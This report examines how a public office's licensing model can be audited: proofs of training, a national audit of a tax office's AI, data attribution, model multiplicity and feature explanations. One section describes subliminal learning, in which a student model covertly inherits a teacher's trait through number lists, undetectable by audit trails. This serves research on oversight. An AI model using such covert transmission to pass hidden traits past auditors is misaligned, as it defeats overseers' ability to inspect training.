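Zero-knowledge proofs of training do not require that trust, but they have been very slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. To avoid this delay, they prove how well a committed model performs on test data that the auditor chooses afterwards, rather than proving its training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves the training steps, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing language model with extra data. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a response came from a model trained on an authorised dataset.

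*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) covers models built with XGBoost, a popular program for tables of data that a licensing office might use. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The method proves that every question in the finished trees was the best available one and that every value at the end of a branch follows from the data, without repeating the training. To avoid differences in rounding, it uses a version of XGBoost with fixed-point arithmetic, whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard program's.

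| Method | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Melissaris and colleagues | An XGBoost model came from the committed data | 22 to 38 minutes and 61 GB of network traffic for 30,001 credit records |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step of fine-tuning a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step to prove; 0.18 seconds to check the final proof |
| *ZKPROV* | A response came from a model trained on an authorised dataset | 0.84 seconds to prove, with one dataset |
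| Liang and colleagues | A committed model's result on the auditor's test | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, counting the main operations only |
| Xia and colleagues | Sampled training steps match the records | 49% and 67% less time than plain random sampling for two kinds of cheating; 38% more for a third |
| *Attestable Audits* | Which model passed an audit and is now running | Perhaps five times the normal running cost, on suitable graphics processors |

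At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning one after another would take about 47 hours. A bank could manage that, but a small office might not. Melissaris and colleagues needed between 53 and 93 minutes for a dataset of 50,000 forestry records, which is about the size of the taxi office's archive. If the office used XGBoost, computing time would no longer be a good reason to skip the proof.

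More basically, the proof shows only that the training program produces the committed model from the committed data. If the office deleted 500 granted licences from district 7 before committing to the data, the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the office would have to deposit a fingerprint of each decision when the officer makes it, years before anyone thinks of training a model. Few archives of past decisions will have such fingerprints.

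A 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the data and the model, and auditors can later request calculations on them. An ombudsman could ask how many of the training files from a particular district were refusals and get a proven answer without reading anyone's file.

### What a perfect trail establishes

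If the taxi office has done everything right, its records establish that this model and this file produced the score, that the office set the threshold in March, before the application came in September, that nobody has changed the entry since, and that the same input gives 0.41 again.

These facts show that the office did not mix up two applicants, change the model for this driver or invent the score after receiving a lawyer's letter. The trail doesn't show whether the complaint against the driver was true, whether the officers who produced the labels applied the licensing rules properly, or whether a minor complaint and a home district are grounds for refusal. If the model is a large network, the trail also doesn't explain why the score was 0.41, because someone can replay a calculation exactly without knowing which features mattered.

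Experiments on subliminal learning show that a complete copy of the training data doesn't necessarily reveal every influence on the model, so even a patient reader could miss a problem.

### A trait that no reader could see

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student becomes more likely to name the cat, although its fine-tuning data contained only lists like "412, 533, 654".

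*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises a theorem that Cloud and colleagues also proved. If the teacher and student started from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher on average, whatever the data are about.

A simplified case shows why. Let the student have the original parameters, and let the teacher's differ from them by a small shift $d$, which includes the love of cats. For some input, let $g$ list how much the output changes when each parameter increases slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot d$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta\,(g \cdot d)\,g$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $d$:

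$$\eta\,(g \cdot d)\,(g \cdot d) = \eta\,(g \cdot d)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move along that direction. The calculation doesn't require the input to mention cats.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model, trained with its standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, against a baseline of 8.9%. An auditor who tested the model without the instruction could easily have missed its preference for wolves.

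Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect while training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the original training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

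Tang and colleagues also looked for what carried the preference. They counted how often the teacher used each number, then drew numbers at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the ones before it. These random lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. So at least part of the preference was carried by slightly unusual frequencies across thousands of rows, and reading any one row would have revealed nothing. A statistician could find the difference by comparing the frequencies with those of an unmodified model, but would have no reason to connect it with cats.

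Auditors who know which trait to look for may still miss what a model has learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models sometimes picked up a preference related to the teacher model's instead of the same one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more data strengthened the transfer, even when the researchers excluded from training the first token in each example at which the teacher departed from the original model. With that token excluded, their measure of the trait rose from 1.10 with 10,000 examples to 7.10 with 60,000.

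Even a perfect audit trail would not have detected any of this. Every fingerprint would match and every proof of training would succeed, because the student did learn from the stated numbers. Xia and colleagues state that their method is not meant to detect harmful data that the provider has honestly committed to.

The theorem assumes models that share starting parameters, so it doesn't apply to the taxi office's labels, which came from human officers. The risk arises if the office fine-tunes a language model on summaries or draft decisions written by another language model, especially a version of the same one. If the provenance records name the model that wrote each summary, an auditor can examine that model and its training data. Without those names, the auditor has only the summaries, which may look entirely normal.

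### The audit of the Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) shows that few public bodies have records nearly this good. In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models of its own. None made fully automated decisions, but they helped choose which taxpayers its staff would look at. One was trained on the results of past audits to flag suspicious rental claims.

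The auditors read documents and emails, met staff, walked through the systems and analysed selected models, at a cost of about A$893,000. They concentrated on 14 models that the tax office had put into service since July 2023, and on a group of models for checking work-related expenses. For the 14 models, the Australian National Audit Office reports the following:

| What the auditors looked for | What existed | What was missing |
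|---|---|---|
| Design requirements | 33 documents, covering 12 models | Evidence of approval for 15 documents |
| Code history | Current and past versions for all 14 | Good evidence that someone had reviewed every change |
| Modelling reports | One for each model | Documented approval for any of them |
| Suitability of the data | Approval to extract and process data for 9 models | Sufficient evidence that anyone had assessed whether the data suited each model |
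| Bias and fairness | Nothing from the development phase | An assessment for any of the 14 |
| Tests before use | Signed test memos for 12 models | Performance benchmarks that a model had to meet |
| Monitoring | Technical measures for one model | Evidence of monitoring the effect on results for any model |

The modelling reports had a reasonable standard template, which asked for data sources, the populations covered, how staff had processed the data, the assumptions behind the data and the model, the tests, and a history of runs. But people with editing access to a project could sometimes change a report without approval, and the auditors saw staff review their own changes to code. Staff had also signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents were "reviewed and accepted", including the 15 without evidence of approval. The tax office explained that it finalises these documents on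 delivery and may record updates elsewhere. A cryptographic commitment to such a checklist would have proved when somebody signed it, but not whether the review took place.

Of the 43 models, 32 had no completed data ethics assessment. Some of the 32 were older than the requirement, but 12 of the 22 models that came after it also had no completed assessment. The tax office also couldn't find advice that its internal audit team had given about gaps in its management of AI.

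The expenses models come closest to the taxi driver's problem. The tax office had kept old versions of the code, so it could reproduce results as long as the relevant data survived. For one model, it hadn't recorded which versions of outside software it used, which could prevent an exact replay. For two, it hadn't recorded why it weighted certain criteria as it did. The auditors concluded that the tax office might be technically able to reproduce a result but still have limited ability to explain the reasons for it.

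Keeping everything is difficult. The tax office told the auditors that it has to balance keeping data for replay against deleting data it no longer needs, and that shutting down old systems can also make a replay impossible. A taxi office with 50,000 files of complaints and driving records would face the same choice. Keeping only fingerprints of deleted files would not make replay possible, because a fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a file from it.

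The Australian Taxation Office accepted all seven recommendations from the Australian National Audit Office's audit of its AI governance, according to *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). One was to specify requirements for making its AI reproducible and auditable. The tax office also planned to have a full register of its models, with performance monitoring, by December 2026.

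The Auditor-General wrote that the audit office was still developing the ability to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice. The audit did not cover the tax office's wider data management. In *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*, the audit office lists this as a possible subject for a future audit.

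## Tracing an output back to training examples

A replay can confirm that the model gives the taxi applicant 0.41, but it doesn't show which of the 40,000 old files pushed the score that low. Training data attribution tries to identify those files by estimating, for each file, what the score would have been if the developer had left it out.

The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer removes one file, trains the model again and compares the new score with 0.41. Repeating this for every file takes 40,000 training runs. At three seconds a run, the office's weighted sum would need about 33 hours, which is tolerable for a serious complaint. A network that takes an hour to train would need more than four and a half years on one machine.

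Even good provenance records don't establish whether particular training examples affected an output. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) describes tests on models trained on artificial data tables. Researchers could record how they generated each table, and could also remove tables and retrain the models. In these tests, an association in the provenance records, an influence found by retraining, and a stable attribution were related but distinct. The taxi office may know that 400 of its files came from district 7 and still not know whether those files lowered this applicant's score.

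### Three refusals out of five

Suppose a much simpler model looks up the past cases most similar to a new applicant's and refuses the licence if officers refused more than half of them. It finds five similar cases, of which officers refused three, so it refuses. If any one of those three refusals were removed, officers would have refused two of the remaining four cases, which is exactly half, and the applicant would get the licence. The applicant could therefore point to any of the three as the file that made the difference.

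Suppose there are 500 similar cases and officers refused 300, which is again 60%. Taking out one refusal leaves 299 of 499, or 59.9%, and the model still refuses. No single refusal determined the outcome, although the 300 together did. The model would grant the licence only after 100 of them were removed, leaving 200 of 400.

The answer therefore depends on what counts as one piece of training data. If one strict officer made 100 of those refusals and none of the grants, removing that officer's files would reverse the decision. An oversight body can ask about an officer, a year or a version of the guidance instead of a single file, if the office recorded them.

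### The influence function

The influence function avoids retraining by measuring what happens when a file counts slightly less. Give file $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the developer removes the file. Let $f(w)$ be the model's output after training with those weights. The influence of file $i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to its weight, taken where all the weights are 1, and the estimated output without the file is

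$$f(\text{without } i) \approx f(\text{all files}) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

In the model that looks up similar cases, let $z_i$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant. The output is the weighted share of refusals, so with $n$ similar cases

$$f(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{z_i - f}{n}$$

With 300 refusals out of 500 cases, each refusal has an influence of $(1-0.6)/500 = 0.0008$. The estimated share of refusals after removing one is 0.5992, which is correct to four decimal places. With three refusals out of five cases, the influence is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.52, but the true share is 0.50, so the estimate wrongly predicts that the model would still refuse. The error is larger because the estimate uses a derivative, which describes small changes, and removing one case in five is a large change.

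Large groups cause the same problem. Adding up the influences of 100 of the 500 refusals gives 0.08, so the estimate is again 0.52 when the true value is 0.50. This method relies on what Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, calls the additivity assumption, which breaks down after enough deletions, even with more computing time. Gunn also warns that tests with random deletions may not capture the effect of removing many closely related examples. An auditor studying one strict officer would be removing such a group, so retraining without the officer's files is safer than adding up their influences.

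### MAGIC

The influence function has an exact formula for a weighted sum fitted by least squares, but not for neural networks. For years researchers used approximations for networks, which often predicted the results of retraining badly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found a way to compute the derivative exactly for large networks. Each training step changes the parameters a little, and a file's weight affects the steps that use the file. Their method starts from the finished model's output and works backwards through the training run, using the chain rule to add up each file's effect.

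To test MAGIC, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its actual error on a test example with the error MAGIC had predicted. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the results in the right order. For ResNet-9, an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse when they removed more of the data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, later measured 0.91 for MAGIC on a ResNet-9 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

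These are very good results, but a correlation across random subsets doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction about one driver's licence. If the applicant's score without a certain file would be very close to the 0.5 threshold, even a small error can put the prediction on the wrong side. The office could settle such a case by retraining the model once without that file.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning roughly that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition, and finding a version that does can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the method then leaves out the effect of the data in those early steps. An office that wants this kind of evidence should plan for it before training the model.

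### Error that the data cannot explain

A network trained twice on the same files can produce different scores if the random seed changes. Suppose the office removes file 812 and retrains with three different seeds, and the applicant scores 0.38, 0.44 and 0.53, an average of 0.45. What score should an attribution method predict for the applicant when file 812 is removed?

If $\hat f$ is the predicted score and $f$ is the score after retraining, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

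$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = \underbrace{\left(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

A method that predicts 0.50 has a reducible error of $(0.50-0.45)^2 = 0.0025$, which a better method could eliminate by predicting 0.45. The irreducible error is the variance of the scores, about 0.0038 if these three runs are typical. No method can remove it by studying the files, because the files were the same in every run. The scores varied enough to change the decision, since one of the three runs would have given the applicant a licence and the other two would not.

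The applicant is complaining about one particular model, not about how such models behave on average. To explain that model's output, the office has to fix the random seed and the order of the files, so that the same weights on the training files always produce the same model parameters. The irreducible error is then zero, and every remaining difference comes from the data. The office can do this only if it logged what it needs to replay the training. Otherwise it can say, for example, that removing file 812 raises the score by 0.04 on average, but not what would have happened to this applicant.

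### What it costs

For each output, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining one output of the image classifier took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while two leading earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time stays roughly the same when there are more outputs to explain, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. MAGIC therefore suits an office with one complaint better than a regulator who wants to examine every refusal. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) considers models that answer millions or billions of queries, each of which might need attribution for an audit, and proposes doing most of the computation in advance.

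Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation between outputs. One backward pass through the training run can measure the influences on a weighted combination of many outputs, so they used 50 passes to estimate the influences on 500 outputs of the image classifier. The estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per output. With 100 passes, the correlation rose to 0.45. The method beat the other shortcuts they tried, but its estimates are weak evidence about any one person. An oversight body investigating a single complaint should ask for a separate pass for the output in question.

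Another way to save time is to collect the necessary information while the model trains. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the usual methods need one or two extra passes through the training data afterwards, which often take more computing than the fine-tuning did. Gunn also does most of the computing during training, and proves that the resulting predictions can be as accurate as required. The computing and storage needed grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples them. The proof assumes that the output is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the data don't change it too sharply. Gunn checked this assumption only in a few experiments with microgpt, a very small language model, so it is too early to rely on the method in an audit.

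### When the auditor has only the finished model

An ombudsman may receive the finished model and the old files, but no training code and no record of the training steps. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that someone in this position cannot repeat the training run with a file left out, and can only ask how sensitive the finished model is to that file.

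To measure this, Wei and colleagues continue training the finished model, once with all the files and once without the file in question, and compare the two outputs. Both copies get extra training, so the comparison cancels out most of the changes it would have caused anyway. They repeat this with the files in different random orders and average the results. The average measures how sensitive the finished model is to the file, so it could miss a file that mattered early in the original training but makes little difference now.

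Further training for every file takes a lot of computation, so they also tested faster approximations, on data that included credit records from the scoring company FICO. The simplest methods compare the direction in which a training file would push the parameters with the direction that would change the output. Their results sometimes matched those of further training closely at first, but the match got worse as training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as closely as the simple methods did at their best. All the approximations worked much less well on images and text than on tables. A licensing office's data are a table, which is encouraging, but an auditor should still check the approximations against further training on a sample of files.

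Someone who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute and study that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that this works reasonably well if the substitute belongs to the same architecture family as the real model, even at a different size. It failed with a substitute from a different family, even when they could query the real model and train the substitute to imitate its answers. An ombudsman who cannot get the model should therefore at least insist on knowing its architecture family.

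Zhang and colleagues also got informative attribution scores from models they had not trained at all. Skipping training saves computing power, but the result is also a reason for caution. An untrained model has learned nothing from the officers' decisions, so useful-looking scores for it must reflect something else, perhaps just which files resemble each other.

### Attribution decay

The example with 300 refusals out of 500 suggests that each file matters less as the training set grows. Dai and Gifford found this in image generators and called it attribution decay (*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, 2026). Their method is exact, at least for the special models they built.

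A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Dai and Gifford trained many small diffusion models on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To find out what the combined model would have produced without a particular training picture, they switched off every small model trained on it and generated the image again from the same noise.

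The method has to remove one picture without losing any others. Each picture gets its own string of zeros and ones, and all the strings have the same number of ones. A component trains on the picture only if the digit in that component's position is 1. With four components and two ones per string, there are six possible strings: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the picture with the string 1100 means switching off components 1 and 2. Each of the other five pictures has a 1 in position 3 or 4, so at least one component that is still on has learned from it. The number of possible strings grows quickly with the number of components. Most of the combined models in an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), had 22 components, which allows up to 705,432 strings.

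In the 2026 study, the researchers built 24 of these combined models on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they looked for the training image whose removal changed it most. This largest change tended to be smaller for models trained on more images, whether the researchers compared pixels or used a measure of what the pictures showed. The same happened when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works by one artist. In a test with images made of pure black and white pixels, 14 out of 3,731 generated images stayed identical no matter which training image they removed.

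Dai and Gifford found the same decline when they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, on sets of 256 and 1,024 images, which suggests that the unusual design did not cause it. They also tested whether the decline occurs only because one picture is a smaller fraction of a larger set. They divided the data into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the proportion constant, and the decline persisted. However, large random groups resemble one another, and one strict officer's files are not a random group, so removing them might have a bigger effect.

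They found that similarity became a less reliable guide to influence as the training set grew, which should worry an office that plans to answer complaints by showing people the most similar old case. For one image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training picture was an 18th-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works hardly changed the generated image. With a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the artist behind the closest match changed the image significantly.

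All of this concerns image generators. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes whether it holds for large language models as an open question. Applying it to models that decide cases is also an inference. Dai and Gifford conjecture that the decay happens because large datasets repeat the same information in many places. If so, the decay should also affect other kinds of model, including one trained on thousands of routine licence applications.

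But some applicants have far fewer similar cases in a licensing archive than others. A driver with an ordinary record has hundreds, while one with a foreign licence and an unusual complaint may have five. A single old file could decide that driver's case, even in an archive of 40,000. A tiny change in the score can also reverse a decision when the score is close to the threshold, at 0.499 for example, but not when it is 0.2. Image generators have exceptions as well. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on around a billion images reproduced a training picture almost exactly about once in a million attempts.

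Dai told MIT that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, "that piece of data didn't affect the output". If this test were applied to each of the 300 refusals in turn, none would count as having affected the decision, although the model would have granted the licence if all 300 had been removed. It is reasonable to conclude that nobody can attribute the decision to any one file, but the officers' past refusals did contribute to it together. Dai and Gifford accept that attribution to larger groups may still be possible.

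### Equally accurate models that disagree

The office could have trained a slightly different model that was just as accurate and gave this driver a licence. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall accuracy make different decisions about the same person. It can arise from the choice of features, the settings or the sample of old files. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on a single model exposes some patients to results that depend on a random seed.

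Suppose the taxi office trains two networks, and each matches the officers' decisions in 9,300 of the 10,000 test cases. The networks agree with each other about every applicant if they differ from the officers on the same 700 cases, but they disagree about 1,400 applicants if none of those cases overlap. Each network's rate of agreement with the officers is 93% either way, so we can't tell from that rate which is true.

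Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The researchers built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, but for about 30% of the people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. This share is much larger than the 9% disagreement between two random models because one differing prediction among the 78 is enough to count as a conflict, even though it hardly affects how often two random models agree.

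Most of the conflicts involved people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo consider the problem limited, because models with these error rates could in theory have disagreed much more. Their labels record whether people returned to prison, so the rates for a model trained on officers' decisions could be higher or lower.

The 78 models also gave very different weights to the features, even though their predictions about people mostly matched. Two equally good taxi models might both reject the same driver, one mainly because of a complaint and the other because of the driver's home district. A correct explanation of one model would be wrong for the other.

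An office can measure how much equally good models disagree about a single case. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio, the share of these models that give the minority answer. If 35 out of 100 models would grant the licence and 65 would refuse it, the ratio is 0.35. The ratio reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models split evenly.

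The amount of conflict found depends heavily on which models are compared. Frohnapfel and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which coin flips decided half the cases. Models trained on the same sample behaved alike even on those cases, which hid most of the conflict. Training only 200 models on random resamples of the data approximated the true conflict well. For the taxi office's weighted sum, changing the seed would reveal almost no conflict, but resampling the files would change the weights and might move this applicant's score from 0.41 to above 0.5.

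Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act supports reporting such figures because a high-risk system's documentation must cover its accuracy for specific persons. The provision also mentions groups of persons, so a provider could reply that group figures are enough.

When good models disagree about a driver, an office could send the case to an officer. Singh and Castillo suggest resolving the doubt in the person's favour by using the lowest risk score any of the models gives. In their test, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, compared with their basic scoring model, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. In taxi licensing, missing drivers who pose a risk would endanger passengers.

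*Data as a Lever* (2025) reports a widespread concern that a decision is not adequately justified if the model was chosen arbitrarily from a set of equally good ones. It also mentions that variety among models has an advantage, because people rejected by a single dominant system might be shut out everywhere. This variety can help a job applicant who can try another employer, but it is less useful to a taxi driver, who usually has only one licensing office.

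Agreement between models doesn't make a refusal right either. If every model has learned the officers' shared distrust of one district, the conflict ratio for a driver from there could be zero.

### A correct list of influential files

Suppose the office has kept every record, fixed the random seed and checked its results by retraining. It reports that three old refusals lowered the applicant's score the most, and that without them the score would have been 0.52. The oversight body opens the files. In the first, the officer refused a driver with a driving ban, which this applicant doesn't have. In the second, the officer misread a date. In the third, an appeal reversed the refusal after the office had trained the model.

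All three files helped cause the score, and they lowered it as much as three correct refusals with the same features would have. A file's influence depends on its features, its label, the other files and the training procedure, not on whether the officer was right or which licensing rule the officer applied.

The list is still useful because it helps the oversight body find the files to open. If correcting a misread date reverses the refusal, that is a good reason to reconsider it. But even if all three officers had correctly refused drivers with serious complaints, the office could not refuse this applicant on that ground without showing that this applicant's complaint was serious too, and the list contains no information about that.

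## Explanations computed after the decision

A refused applicant may care more about which facts in their own file influenced the score than about which old files did. An office can use a post-hoc method to identify those facts. LIME fits a simple model to the real model's behaviour near the applicant's case, Shapley values divide the score among the features, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. All three need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

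Two invented models show how the methods differ. Both use only two facts: whether the applicant has an unpaid fine and whether a certificate is missing. Unlike in the taxi model, a high score counts against the applicant, and the office refuses anyone who scores 0.4 or more. Model A gives a score of 1 if both problems are present and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 0.5 for each problem. An applicant with both problems scores 1 under either model, so the office refuses the licence.

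### LIME

LIME first creates variations of the applicant's file, for instance by leaving out the fine, the missing certificate, or both. It runs each variation through the model and records the score. It then fits a weighted sum to these scores by least squares, counting variations more heavily if they resemble the real file. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation.

Model B is already a weighted sum, so LIME finds its weights, 0.5 for each problem. For model A, the result depends on how much the distant variations count. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there is a fine and $x_2$ be 1 if the certificate is missing. If LIME uses only the real file and the two variations with one problem removed, the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ fits perfectly, and each problem gets a weight of 1. If LIME counts all four combinations equally, the best fit is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.25$, with the same weights as for model B.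 This sum fits poorly, since it gives the applicant 0.75 instead of 1. An office that reports LIME weights should also report how it chose the variations and how well the sum fitted.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a score, begin with a baseline, here an applicant with neither problem. Switch the features to the applicant's real values one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of switching:

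$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out another common version, in which $v(S)$ is the model's average output for people who share the applicant's values on $S$.

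With two features there are two orders, so each fraction is one half. For the fine in model A, switching it first changes nothing, and switching it after the certificate raises the score from 0 to 1. In model B, it adds 0.5 either way:

$$\phi_{\text{fine}}^{A} = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{fine}}^{B} = \tfrac12(0.5-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5$$

The same calculation gives the certificate 0.5 in both models.

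Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Features that play interchangeable roles get equal values, and a feature that never changes the score gets zero. For a weighted sum, each value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so the 0.06 and 0.15 that the readable taxi model subtracted are already Shapley values. The calculation can be long for other models because twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual software, often estimates the values from a sample.

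The scores also depend on the baseline, which is the applicant used for comparison. If that applicant has the fine but is not missing the certificate, then under model A the missing certificate gets the whole score of 1 and the fine gets 0.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method searches for altered versions of the file that the model would approve. It ranks them by how few features they change, how small the changes are or how realistic the result looks, and reports one near the top. A program called DiCE includes a simple random version of this search that replaces one feature with the value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first approval.

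For model A, the search soon finds that removing either problem is enough. For model B, removing one leaves a score of 0.5, which is still a refusal, so the applicant has to fix both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both problems | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one problem | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, nearest variations only | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
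| LIME, all four combinations equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest change that wins approval | Remove either problem | Remove both problems |

An applicant who reads that each problem contributed 0.5 might pay the fine and apply again. The office would then approve the application under model A but refuse it again under model B, although the Shapley values were the same and correct in both cases.

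### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that much the same can happen with large models. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from the baseline to the case, but it does not cover LIME.

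The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the small interval under study. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values, but the yes-or-no features of models A and B have only two, so they illustrate the problem without being covered by the theorem. The second assumption is that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

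Now suppose an auditor sees only the attribution and wants to know whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases slightly. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the auditor's lowest chance of a correct answer over all models in the family that rise in one given way, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the lowest chance over all those that fall in one given way. Whatever rule the auditor uses,

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

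Tossing a coin already achieves $0.5 + 0.5$. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as a score that responds to the feature and one that doesn't.

If a model's only feature is age, completeness requires the attribution to age to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. With a score of 0.6 and an average of 0.5, the attribution is 0.1. This doesn't show whether the score is rising, falling or flat around the applicant's age, because different scores at distant ages can keep the average at 0.5 in each case.

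"No better than guessing" here describes the worst case over a whole family of models, so some SHAP values can still be useful. SHAP is exact for a weighted sum, and an auditor who knows that the model is simple can rule out the worst cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one simple family of curves drawn at random, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

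### Asking the model directly

They advise choosing a precise question and then querying the model. An auditor who wants to know whether the fine alone caused the refusal can remove it and run the file again. This single query distinguishes model A from model B, which the Shapley values could not do.

A feature with many possible values needs more queries. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of length $\delta$. A bump of that height has a base about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so $n$ random queries find it with probability

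$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

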